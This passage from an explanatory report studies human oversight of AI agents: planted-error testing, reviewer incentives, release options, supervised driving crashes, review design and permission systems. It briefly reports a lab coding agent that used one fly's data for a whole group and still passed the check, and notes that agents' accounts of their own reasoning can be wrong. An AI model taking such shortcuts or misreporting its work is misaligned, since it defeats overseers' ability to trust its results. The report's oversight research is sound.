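Planting errors probably helps people catch more real ones, at least when the planted errors resemble the real ones, but some of the gain may come from people rejecting more outputs, correct or not. A company's feedback can add to this effect. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report a cancer. Companies should therefore tell reviewers about the correct outputs they rejected as well as the planted errors they missed.

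This also means that the test changes how well approvers check. If 2% of an agent's decisions are wrong and the insurer plants errors in another 2%, approvers come across about twice as many errors as before. They may check more carefully while the test lasts and relax when it ends. The insurer can look for this effect by planting errors in 1% of decisions in some weeks and 4% in others. If the catch rate is higher in the 4% weeks, a three-week test will overstate how well people check during the rest of the year. One solution is to plant errors permanently.

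### Why paying for accuracy becomes so expensive

Measuring how well people check doesn't give them a reason to do it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argue that motivating reviewers gets harder as AI improves. Checking takes effort even when outputs are almost always right, so the pay needed to keep reviewers checking rises sharply as errors become rarer. Bastani and Cachon call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, it can lead a sensible company to delay adopting the AI, let it work unchecked, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, even when a person working with the better AI would do the best work.

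Suppose the company pays the reviewer a fixed amount *R* for each correct final output. The reviewer is then paid with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the error rate and *q* the catch rate. Raising the catch rate by ten percentage points raises this probability by only 10*p* percentage points, which is 0.2 points at an error rate of 2%.

Suppose again that a check with catch rate *q* costs the approver 25*q*² dollars' worth of effort. They will put in more effort until the extra cost, 50*q*, equals the extra reward, *Rp*. To get a catch rate of 60%, the insurer must set *Rp* at 30 dollars, which means that *R* is 30/*p*:

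| Error rate | Pay for each correct decision | Average pay per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 dollars | 288 dollars |
| 5% | 600 dollars | 588 dollars |
| 2% | 1,500 dollars | 1,488 dollars |

The approver's effort is worth only 9 dollars per claim at every error rate. Nearly all of the money rewards decisions the agent would have got right anyway.

Yin and colleagues prove this more generally. Their theorem assumes that extra effort becomes steadily more burdensome and less productive, and that reviewers care only about their average pay minus their effort. If pay depends linearly on accuracy, then keeping effort above any given level costs at least *C*/*p* per output, where *C* is a constant that depends on that level. Ordinary spot checks don't reduce this cost. If the insurer audits one claim in ten and pays only for those, it has to pay ten times as much for each, because the audited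 claims are just as unlikely to contain an error as the rest.

More complicated rules, such as a bonus for a whole batch without mistakes, may slow the growth in cost but cannot stop it. Yin and colleagues show that under any rule based only on accuracy, the cost of motivating the same reviewers rises at least as fast as log(1/*p*), where *p* is the error rate. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, 1/*p* grows tenfold but log(1/*p*) only doubles.

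The theorem also assumes that pay is never negative, which rules out large fines. A fine of 1,500 dollars for each wrong decision the approver missed would also produce a 60% catch rate at a 2% error rate. The fines would average 12 dollars per claim, which the insurer could add to the approver's salary. But at an error rate of 0.2%, the fine would have to be 15,000 dollars. Hardly anyone would accept such a job, and those who did might avoid the fines by settling every claim by hand.

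### Paying people to catch planted errors

Yin and colleagues' solution is to pay a bonus for each planted error that a reviewer corrects. If a share *ρ* of outputs contain planted errors and the bonus is *b*, better checking raises the reviewer's expected pay at a rate of *ρb*, however reliable the AI is. In their notation, a reviewer chooses the effort *e* at which

*ρ* × *μ*(*b*) × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*).

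Here *μ*(*b*) is how much the reviewer values the bonus, *q*′(*e*) is how much a little more effort raises the catch rate, and *c*′(*e*) is how much that extra effort burdens them. The error rate *p* does not appear in the formula.

In the insurance example, *ρb* has to be 30 dollars. If 5% of claims have planted errors, the bonus is therefore 600 dollars, and the approver earns it on 60% of the claims with planted errors. The bonuses cost an average of 18 dollars per claim processed, whether the agent's error rate is 10%, 2% or 0.1%. This doesn't include the work of preparing the planted errors.

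That makes careful checking affordable, but not always worthwhile. At an error rate of 2%, the bonuses save more than they cost only if the average error costs more than $1,500, so the insurer would lose money by offering them on small claims.

The scheme works only if approvers can't tell planted errors from ordinary work. Suppose an approver learns to recognize 80% of the planted errors at a glance. Each remaining claim then has only about a 1% chance of containing one, instead of 5%. By the same calculation, the approver will check those claims just carefully enough to catch about 12% of errors. But they will still flag every planted error they recognize, to collect the bonus, so their measured catch rate will be over 80% and the insurer will think checking has improved even though it has almost stopped.

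Yin and colleagues accept that the incentive disappears if people can recognize every planted error. They tested a milder case, in which reviewers who had looked at an ordinary task put the chance that it was planted at 80% of the actual chance before looking. The scheme still beat the alternatives. They add that slightly artificial errors do little damage if reviewers can recognize them only by doing the check. For example, an altered figure in a claim summary is fine if the approver has to open the policy to see that it is wrong.

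The model also assumes that reviewers never reject a correct output. Real reviewers with a chance of earning 600 dollars might reject anything that looked slightly odd. A bonus for catches should therefore come with a deduction for rejecting correct work, and the company has to pay an expert to judge the rejections.

### Whether people respond as the model predicts

Yin and colleagues' experiments used only simulated reviewers. In one test, the researchers made them respond only 25% to 75% as strongly to the bonus as the company expected, and the scheme still gave more precise results than the alternatives for the same budget. But at half the expected response, the approver in the insurance example would catch 30% of errors instead of 60%. If the planted errors are realistic, the insurer would at least see this in its results and could change the bonus.

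People are also less motivated by money than the model assumes. It predicts that someone on a flat wage will not check at all, and that someone on a modest accuracy bonus will check very little once the AI is very reliable. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who could earn a bonus for accuracy, spent less time when the algorithm was 85% accurate than when it was 75% accurate, which fits the model. But they spent just as long on each application when it was almost perfect. The model may therefore predict the direction in which effort changes better than how much effort remains.

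The best experimental evidence on bonuses comes from Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*. They start from a model in which a person can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. A rational person accepts if the AI's chance of being right is at least

*P* − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*),

where *P* is the person's own chance of being right, *λ* the cost of the effort, *γ* the reward for a correct answer and *β* the penalty for a wrong one. If a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort is worth a penny, someone who would be right 80% of the time should accept an AI that is right only 64% of the time. They know their own answer would be better, but it isn't worth the trouble.

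Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify 30 distorted photographs with an AI's help, under one of three payment schemes that each paid at most £1.80. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to work out the answer themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for working out a correct answer on photographs where the AI had low confidence. This targeted bonus reduced over-reliance on the AI and improved the accuracy of the final answers. The 3-pence bonus led some people to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy.

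This supports the idea that people respond to small payments and that what the payments reward matters a great deal. It is only indirect evidence for bonuses on planted errors, since the experiment rewarded people for working independently, whether or not the AI was wrong. The experiment also relied on the AI's confidence to predict its mistakes, and an agent's confidence is often a poor guide to its mistakes. An insurer could test Yin and colleagues' scheme directly by planting errors in everyone's work, paying the bonus to a randomly chosen half of its approvers, and auditing both groups' finished claims for the agent's own mistakes.

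## Deciding what to release and how much to automate

Once an insurer knows how often its claims agent is wrong and how many of those mistakes its approvers catch, it can decide which claims to give the agent. It has four main options. In a *narrow release*, the insurer uses the agent only for claims well within the agent's reliability limit. In a *checked release*, it uses the agent at that limit and relies on a person to catch the errors. In *full automation*, the agent handles the whole task unchecked because its errors have become tolerable. In a *split*, people handle the claims where the agent is likely to fail, and the agent handles the rest.

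Each option makes different demands:

| Option | Error rate | Harm from an error | Reversibility | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow release | Very low on the chosen tasks | Can be fairly high, because errors are rare | Helpful | Matters little |
| Checked release | Can be too high to leave unchecked | Low enough to tolerate the errors people miss | The overseer needs time to step in before the harm becomes permanent | High, and measured |
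| Full automation | Low across the whole task | Low enough that a check would cost more than it saves | Very helpful, because nobody stops errors in advance | Irrelevant |
| Split | Low on the product's share of cases, but can be high on the rest | Low enough to tolerate errors in the product's share | Helpful | Matters little if the sorting is good |

A narrow release and a split both leave some work to people. In a narrow release, the company rules out whole kinds of work, including many cases the product would get right. With a split, the company decides case by case whether to use the product. It can then use the product for more of the work, but only if it can tell in advance which cases the product is likely to get wrong.

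The choice also affects who can oversee the product. *It's time to be right*, a talk by an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, sorts AI agents by how often they make mistakes and how serious the mistakes are. According to the talk, anyone can use an agent whose mistakes are rare and minor, but hardly anyone can use one whose mistakes are frequent and serious. If the mistakes are rare but serious, the agent is useful mainly to experts who can review and debug its work. That is sensible, but experts also tend to miss errors when they are rare, so expertise alone does not make a release that relies on human checking safe.

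### The four options at one insurer

Suppose the insurer gets 1,000 claims a day, of which 800 are simple and 200 complicated. The agent is wrong on 1% of the simple claims and 21% of the complicated ones. Half of the simple claims are for spoiled food, and the agent is wrong on 0.2% of those. As before, settling a claim by hand costs $20 and goes wrong 3% of the time, a check costs $5 and catches 60% of errors, and each wrong decision that gets through costs $400.

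| Option | Who does what | Wrong decisions per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | People settle everything | 30 | 32,000 dollars |
| Narrow release | The agent settles spoiled-food claims, people settle the rest | 19 | 19,500 dollars |
| Checked release | The agent decides every claim, an approver checks each one | 20 | 13,000 dollars |
| Full automation | The agent settles everything | 50 | 20,000 dollars |
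| Split | The agent settles simple claims, people settle complicated ones | 14 | 9,600 dollars |

The split is best here because people are much better than the agent at complicated claims, and because checking a simple claim costs more than it saves.

The results of the checked release depend heavily on the share of the agent's errors that approvers catch. They would have to catch 77% to match the split. If they caught less than 25%, the insurer would do better to let the agent settle everything without them. The testers who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would have been well below that threshold.

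The split depends instead on sending people the claims the agent is more likely to get wrong. If about a third of the complicated claims went to the agent by mistake, the split would cost as much as the checked release. If the agent got 5% of every kind of claim wrong, having people handle 200 claims and leaving the rest unchecked would cost $22,400 a day, far more than checking everything.

Reversibility can change the ranking too. If the insurer could correct three quarters of wrong decisions for 40 dollars each, the average error would cost 130 dollars. Full automation would then cost 6,500 dollars a day and the checked release 7,600, so correcting mistakes after customers complained would be cheaper than looking for them beforehand. The split would still be slightly cheaper than either. If errors cost 40,000 dollars each, the insurer should keep the split and also check the simple claims,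 since 4,000 dollars' worth of checks would prevent about 192,000 dollars in losses.

The narrow release looks poor in this comparison, but it relies on the fewest estimates. An insurer that has audited the agent only on spoiled-food claims does not know the error rates for other claims or the catch rate. A narrow release lets the insurer start using the agent while it learns those rates.

### People supervising cars

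Driving is a good test of these options because companies have tried both a checked release and full automation. Google started with a checked release in the autumn of 2012, when employees from outside its self-driving car project used the cars for the motorway part of their commute, according to *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) by Waymo, the company that the project became. The volunteers signed a promise to pay attention all the time and knew they were on camera, but one still turned around at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for a laptop. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) describes videos from 2013 in which employees napped, put on make-up and used their phones at up to 56 miles an hour.

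Google also doubted that such drivers could take over in time. It cited a study in which people needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds. It gave up on partial automation and set out to build cars that need no driver. The company has not said how many volunteers stopped paying attention, and it also made the change so that its cars could carry people who cannot drive. Still, a signed promise and a camera, which are among the easiest remedies to try, did not keep these people watching.

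Keeping people's eyes on the road may not be enough either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 people supervised a highly reliable car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation could not detect. Of the 76 drivers in the main comparison, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. They had been told that the car might not respond to objects in its lane, and the car had reminded them to watch the road whenever they looked away too much.

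*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) looked more closely at those 76 drivers. The object came fully into view about three seconds before the car would reach it. Having to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how drivers responded. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but they gave that rating after the event, so the crash may have affected it. People on a test track may also assume that nobody will let them come to harm. Even so, the drivers who crashed failed in much the same way as the students who opened every reading in the life-support simulation and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

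Supervising also seems to slow people down compared with driving. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, people reacted later to hazards when they were supervising. (*Level 2* systems steer and control the speed but need constant supervision.)

### The Uber crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a checked release in which almost every safeguard depended on one person.

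The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognized her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency if braking could not prevent the crash, and relied on the operator to step in. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking to avoid interference between radars. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about one second before the impact. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

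The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. After the crash, the company brought back the second operator, kept Volvo's braking system on and installed cameras that raise an alarm when an operator looks away for several seconds.

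One crash can't show how often operators looked away, and streaming a video broke the rules as well as being a sign of complacency. But Uber knew that its system was unfinished and that a missed error could kill someone. Operators supervising such a system need to catch a very high share of its errors, and Uber could have checked its recordings to see whether its operators were even watching.

### What insurers' data show

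Supervised driving systems have been on public roads for years, so crash records offer a broader test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) reports little evidence that these systems prevent crashes. By contrast, emergency braking clearly helps. Nissan Rogues with automatic braking and collision warnings had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with neither feature.

Nissan Rogues with the company's supervised system have fewer rear-end crashes, but something else about the cars or their owners is probably responsible. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, found that they had 26% fewer of these crashes on motorways and similar roads than Rogues with only automatic braking. The difference was larger, at 43%, on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less, where drivers would seldom use the system. One possible explanation is that cars with the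 system generally had better headlights. BMW's supervised system made no significant difference to the crashes Cicchino studied.

The records do not show whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and the cars date from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. The records also do not show that supervised driving is more dangerous than ordinary driving. They do suggest that the car backs up the driver better than the driver backs up the car. Researchers including de Winter, of Delft University of Technology, have explored extending this approach with automation that takes over only when the driver is distracted.

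Manufacturers could also do more to keep drivers watching. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated the safeguards of 14 supervised systems, 11 as poor and only one as acceptable.

### Supervised cars and driverless taxis in late 2026

Both approaches are now in wide use. Tesla still sells driver assistance that a person has to supervise, and people still die in crashes while it is on. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three such crashes found in partly redacted federal records. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another, which killed a man in an oncoming lane or nearby roadway.

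These reports can't show what share of the system's errors drivers catch, because nobody counts the ones they correct. A crash also doesn't always mean that the driver missed an error. In one fatal crash, the driver had overridden the system (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

Waymo fully automated its taxis but limited where they ran. In 2017 it was carrying passengers only around Phoenix, on well-mapped roads where it had tested extensively. It has since taken its driverless taxis to 14 US cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In California alone it gave about 1.5 million rides in September 2026, based on the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The number of rides shows that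 a company can run such a service on a large scale, but the case for full automation depends on whether its cars crash less often than human drivers, which the number of rides does not measure.

Tesla is now trying full automation too. In September 2026 it began a commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October NHTSA also began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). A passenger can't slow down a car that has no pedals, so Tesla has to find such errors another way.

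### What office work does not share with driving

The biggest difference between driving and most office work is how much time people have to act on an error. The test-track drivers had about three seconds, and an attentive operator in the Uber car would have had two to four. If it takes five seconds to regain control, someone who has stopped paying attention can't respond within three, however skilled they are. An approver has minutes for each claim, and the insurer can hold a payment overnight if the approver needs longer.

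An approver can also send a doubtful claim to a colleague, while a driver has to deal with a problem personally and at once. Many of an insurer's wrong payments are reversible, unlike a fatal crash. In these respects, a checked release should work better in an office than on the road.

In other respects, human oversight may work worse for insurance summaries than for driving. A driver can see that the car is heading for a garbage bag, but a misread exclusion looks like any other line in a summary. Drivers also have their own safety at stake, and a crash makes a missed error obvious, while a wrongly refused claim may never be discovered. The evidence from driving therefore applies best to agents whose actions, such as deleting files or sending money, take effect immediately. A company can make such an agent much easier to oversee by delaying its actions.

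### Whether more automation makes failures worse

A company also has to decide how much of each task to automate. An agent could just gather the facts of an insurance claim, or it could also work out whether the policy covers the loss, recommend a payment, or make the payment itself. Researchers say the *degree of automation* rises as a machine takes over later stages of the work or does more within a stage.

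In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. They then averaged the results:

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
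|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| How hard people felt they were working | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve performance when it worked and worsen performance when it failed. The trade-off seemed sharpest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of aid, the degree of automation had a correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if breakdowns are a serious concern.

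The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it seems to come from only two experiments, both by the same group in Berlin. One of them, a life-support simulation by Manzey and colleagues, compared an aid that only diagnosed faults with a second that also recommended repairs and a third that carried them out as well. Students had trouble taking over again after using the most automated aid, but complacency and automation bias appeared with all three.

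The meta-analysis measured performance after a complete breakdown, when people know they have to take over, so it provides little evidence about whether they notice a silent error. An insurer could use it to judge how well approvers might cope if the agent went offline after a storm and they had to settle every claim themselves, but not to judge how many misread exclusions they catch on an ordinary day.

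Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the results apply to complex workplaces. Participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. The other four showed no consistent correlation with routine performance (−0.82, 0, 0 and 1). Only one of those four measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear operators worked in a realistic simulator with four degrees of automation. More automation did not affect their routine performance, and it improved their awareness of the situation instead of reducing it.

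Their criticism weakens the meta-analysis but does not refute it. The ranking method treats statistically insignificant differences as no difference, so it could easily miss a real effect in small experiments with professionals. The trade-off is fairly well supported for students doing laboratory tasks but unproven for experts. An insurer can test it with little effort by switching the agent off for a morning and seeing how well its approvers manage without it.

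### Using weaker AI on purpose

If reliable AI makes people careless, a company might get better results from less reliable AI. This idea has some support. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study spent longer on each application when their algorithm was less accurate, and the contracting paradox that Bastani and Cachon describe can make a less reliable AI the sensible choice. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than good experience with it, so a few errors might make people much more careful.

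But a weaker AI also gives people more errors to catch. If the better agent is wrong on 2% of claims and the weaker one on 5%, approvers would have to catch 60% of the weaker one's errors to match the better agent with nobody checking it. The extra time the recruiters spent also didn't clearly improve their decisions. Obvious errors may also lead people to stop using the product.

Using the weaker agent also raises a problem of fairness, because some customers would have their claims wrongly refused through errors that the insurer could have avoided but kept to hold its staff's attention. A defender could reply that customers as a group would still gain if fewer errors got through in total. This defence would be reasonable if the insurer had measured the result and had no other way to achieve it, but it would be much harder to make to a patient whose doctor missed a tumour.

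The company can usually make people more alert in other ways. It can plant errors and remove them before they hurt anyone, or let people see the product fail during training. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people who had never seen an aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly.

A less accurate agent can be the better choice if its failures are more predictable. Suppose one agent is wrong on 5% of claims at random, and another is wrong on 6% but makes all its mistakes on the fifth of claims that are complicated. With the first agent, the insurer's best option is to check every claim, which costs 13,000 dollars a day on the earlier figures. With the second, the insurer can leave the simple claims to the agent and have people settle the complicated ones, which costs 6,400 dollars a day. The second agent saves money because approvers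 know which claims need them, and its extra mistakes never reach a customer.

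## Designing the review and keeping reviewers able to do it

Once an insurer has decided which claims an approver will check, it has to decide what the approver sees, in what order, and how many claims arrive in a day. It also has to make sure the approver can still judge a claim after a year of mostly agreeing with an agent.

### Tests, evidence and explanations

The most direct way to help an overseer is to turn silent errors into failed checks, which the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues readily noticed. An insurer could use ordinary software to add up the receipts again and confirm that every clause the agent quotes appears word for word in the customer's policy. Somebody has to write these checks and update them when the policies change. The checks can also reassure people too much, because an agent can quote the wrong clause perfectly, so the approver's screen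 should show what each check covers.

Where no test can settle the matter, the company can show the approver evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared nine ways of helping people check facts. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Each group saw a different combination of an AI fact-checker's search results, the passages it had selected from web pages, its reasoning, verdict and confidence. The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least sure.

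When the fact-checker had judged a sentence correctly, people who saw only the search results and passages were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it had misjudged a sentence, the two groups did about equally well (64.0% and 61.5%). Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to between 84% and 86% when the fact-checker was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong. The explanation made people more likely to agree with the fact-checker whether it was right or wrong. Showing another group two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, neither helped nor harmed their accuracy.

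The evidence that explanations can mislead is stronger than the evidence that passages help. Of the nine kinds of help, only passages significantly raised overall accuracy, and with nine comparisons there is a fair chance that one will look significant by luck. Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with the same pool of people, who had become better at the task. This time passages made no measurable difference, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

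An insurer could apply this by showing reviewers the exclusion and the customer's account of the loss side by side, without the agent's argument. Reviews would take longer, because reviewers would have to read the clause itself instead of a conclusion about it.

### Showing uncertainty and workings

Wickens and colleagues recommended that aids show when their output is uncertain. The Google DeepMind results suggest that confidence is more useful for choosing which cases a person sees than as a number on that person's screen. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. The 280 least certain sentences were about 15% of the total but accounted for nearly half of the AI's mistakes. Having several people check each of those sentences, and keeping the AI's verdict on the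 rest, raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. But people who saw the AI's verdict and its confidence relied on the AI too much, despite a warning that it could be wrong.

With this way of sorting cases, even perfect reviewers could have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%, because more than half of the mistakes were in sentences that no person checked. Running a claims agent 50 times on every claim might also cost more than it saves. A few runs could be enough to identify the claims on which its answer varies, but the insurer would have to test that on its own claims.

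Another option is to show how the AI reached each recommendation. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people, mostly students, chose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on each of 120 missions. An aid recommended one after weighing travel time, fuel, hazards on the route and how easily others could spot the vehicle. It was 65% reliable for some people and 90% for others. A medium-detail display showed the aid's final scores. A high-detail display also showed which hazards the aid had counted and how much each had changed the score, so people could see when it had left one out.

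A *hit* meant that someone accepted a correct recommendation and also judged correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. With medium detail, people using the 65% reliable aid had clearly fewer hits than people using the 90% reliable one. With high detail, the aid's reliability made no significant difference. High detail also raised the average hit rate from 88% to 94% and cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 seconds to 13.5. It therefore seems to protect against disuse of an unreliable product, although the hit rate combines accepting good advice with understanding it.

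The detailed display did not help people catch more errors. With the 90% aid, people rejected about two thirds of the wrong recommendations whichever display they had (65% with high detail and 67% with medium). Among people with high detail, those using the 65% aid rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people stopped studying the aid's workings once it had proved reliable, but the study did not track where anyone looked. Participants learned after every mission whether they had been right, which approvers seldom do. An insurer whose agent is usually right should expect a detailed display to speed up its approvers more than it helps them catch errors.

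### Asking for a judgement first

A reviewer who has to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's cannot simply adopt the AI's answer. Requiring this is one kind of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think a case through before they accept advice. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance. Committing first would also help explain why the clinicians in Goddard's review seldom gave up correct decisions they had already reached.

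The drawback is that the person does the whole task. By the earlier figures, settling a complicated claim by hand costs 20 dollars, and the approver gets 3% of these claims wrong, while the agent gets 21% wrong. If the approver and the agent each decide whether to pay, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 23% of these claims and both be wrong on about 0.6%. If a second look at each disagreement costs another 20 dollars and always finds the right answer, the average cost per claim, including errors, is about 27 dollars, compared with 32 dollars for an approver alone.

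On simple claims, it makes no sense for the approver to decide before seeing the agent's answer. The approver's own judgement alone costs 20 dollars, while the agent with an ordinary check costs 6.60 dollars in total, including the cost of errors that get through. The saving on complicated claims could also disappear if the approver and the agent both misread the same confusing clause.

### Asking for approval less often

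Users approve nearly all of a coding agent's permission requests, often without looking closely, so requests that give them little information are worth removing. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that replaces most requests with a review at the end. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and it shows the agent what changed after each command so the agent can undo its mistakes. By default, the user gets a permission request only when a command tries to access a file outside the project, and the request names the file instead of showing a long command.

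On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS needed user input 0.4 times per task on average, compared with 0.9 without it, and succeeded about as often. In 11 other tasks, an ordinary-looking command secretly destroyed files. Claude Code alone let the damage happen in ten and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it treated the damage as normal behaviour, but the changes were still waiting for the user's decision.

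In these tests, a program answered the permission requests and allowed everything it could. The results therefore show fewer interruptions and better recovery by the agent, but not how many harmful changes a person would reject. A tired user would find the three remaining cases hard to judge, because the agent had found the changes reasonable. YoloFS also cannot make an agent forget a password it has read, so the user has to approve some actions in advance. An insurer could copy the idea by holding the day's payments and showing the approver each recipient and amount, with a button to cancel each payment.

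### Auditing, monitoring and steering agents

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes what oversight involves in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. It distinguishes between auditing finished work, monitoring work in progress, and steering, which means setting the agent's task, limits and permissions beforehand.

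In one audit, the laboratory had asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent's averages were close enough to the right answer to pass. The team found only by going through its work that it had used one fly's data for the whole group, and the averages were close because that fly happened to be typical. An approver who checks only whether the payment looks right could miss a similar shortcut that happened to work, and the agent's next use of it might produce a bad payment.

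To monitor the analysis, the lead researcher relied on a simple plot of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs of a walking fly alternate, so if the two lines do not rise and fall in turn, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. A reviewer can read such a plot in seconds, but it misses some errors. For example, some programming languages number items from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks fine.

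When steering the agent, the team found it hard to decide how much of the method to write into the instructions. In a small trial, an agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but detailed ones cost more to run. Detailed instructions also left the agent less to work out, so its success was weaker evidence of its ability. An insurer has a similar choice, because instructions that cover every exclusion would be a claims manual that somebody has to keep up to date.

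These scientists were looking for faults, and they examined records of each run afterwards instead of supervising the agents live. The fieldwork is therefore good evidence of how errors go unnoticed when results are acceptable, but it cannot show how common those errors are and shows little about live supervision. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene usefully only if they understand the agent, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. They recommend letting people click on any part of a result to see the steps behind it, and advise against relying on the agent's own account of its reasoning, which can be incomplete or wrong.

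### How many cases one person can check

Full records take a long time to read. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents worked out which two US presidential birthplaces are furthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read them.

A company can work out in advance whether its reviewers have enough time. If a real check takes *m* minutes and a reviewer has *T* minutes a day, they can check at most *T*/*m* outputs. If *N* outputs arrive and *mN* is greater than *T*, the reviewer cannot check them all. When a real check catches a share *q* of errors and the reviewer picks cases at random, the overall catch rate is at most

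*q* × *T*/(*mN*).

Here are the results for an approver who has six hours for checking, receives 200 claims and catches 60% of errors in the claims they really check:

| Minutes for a real check | Claims checked | Highest overall catch rate | Approvers needed to check all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 200 | 60% | 1 |
| 5 | 72 | 22% | 3 |
| 10 | 36 | 11% | 6 |
| 30 | 12 | 4% | 17 |

The first row is probably unrealistic for anything but the simplest claims. People in the Google DeepMind study took about 2.4 to 4.6 minutes to check one sentence, depending on the round of the experiment. The programmers who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a short task. An insurer can estimate *m* for its own work by timing experienced approvers on claims with planted errors and using only the times from checks that find the errors.

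Requiring a person to approve every claim does not change any of these numbers. If a real check takes ten minutes, even a conscientious approver who signs off all 200 claims has only glanced at most of them, and a glance may catch a missing receipt but not a misread exclusion.

Approvers catch far more errors when they check the claims most likely to contain them. If the 40 complicated claims among the 200 contain 84% of the errors, an approver who spends all 36 ten-minute checks on them will catch about 45% of all errors instead of 11%. The other 164 claims would go out unchecked, and the insurer should say so openly instead of having the approver sign them.

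Rejections use up time too. Suppose the agent is wrong on 5% of claims, and the approver catches 60% of those errors and wrongly rejects 2% of the correct decisions. They will reject about ten claims a day. If the approver has to settle these by hand, at 20 minutes each, the work takes over three hours and leaves about 50 seconds to check each of the 200 claims. An approver with a daily target would have a strong reason to stop finding errors. The insurer can avoid this by sending rejected claims to a colleague, or by crediting the time they take toward the approver's target.

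### Losing the skill to check

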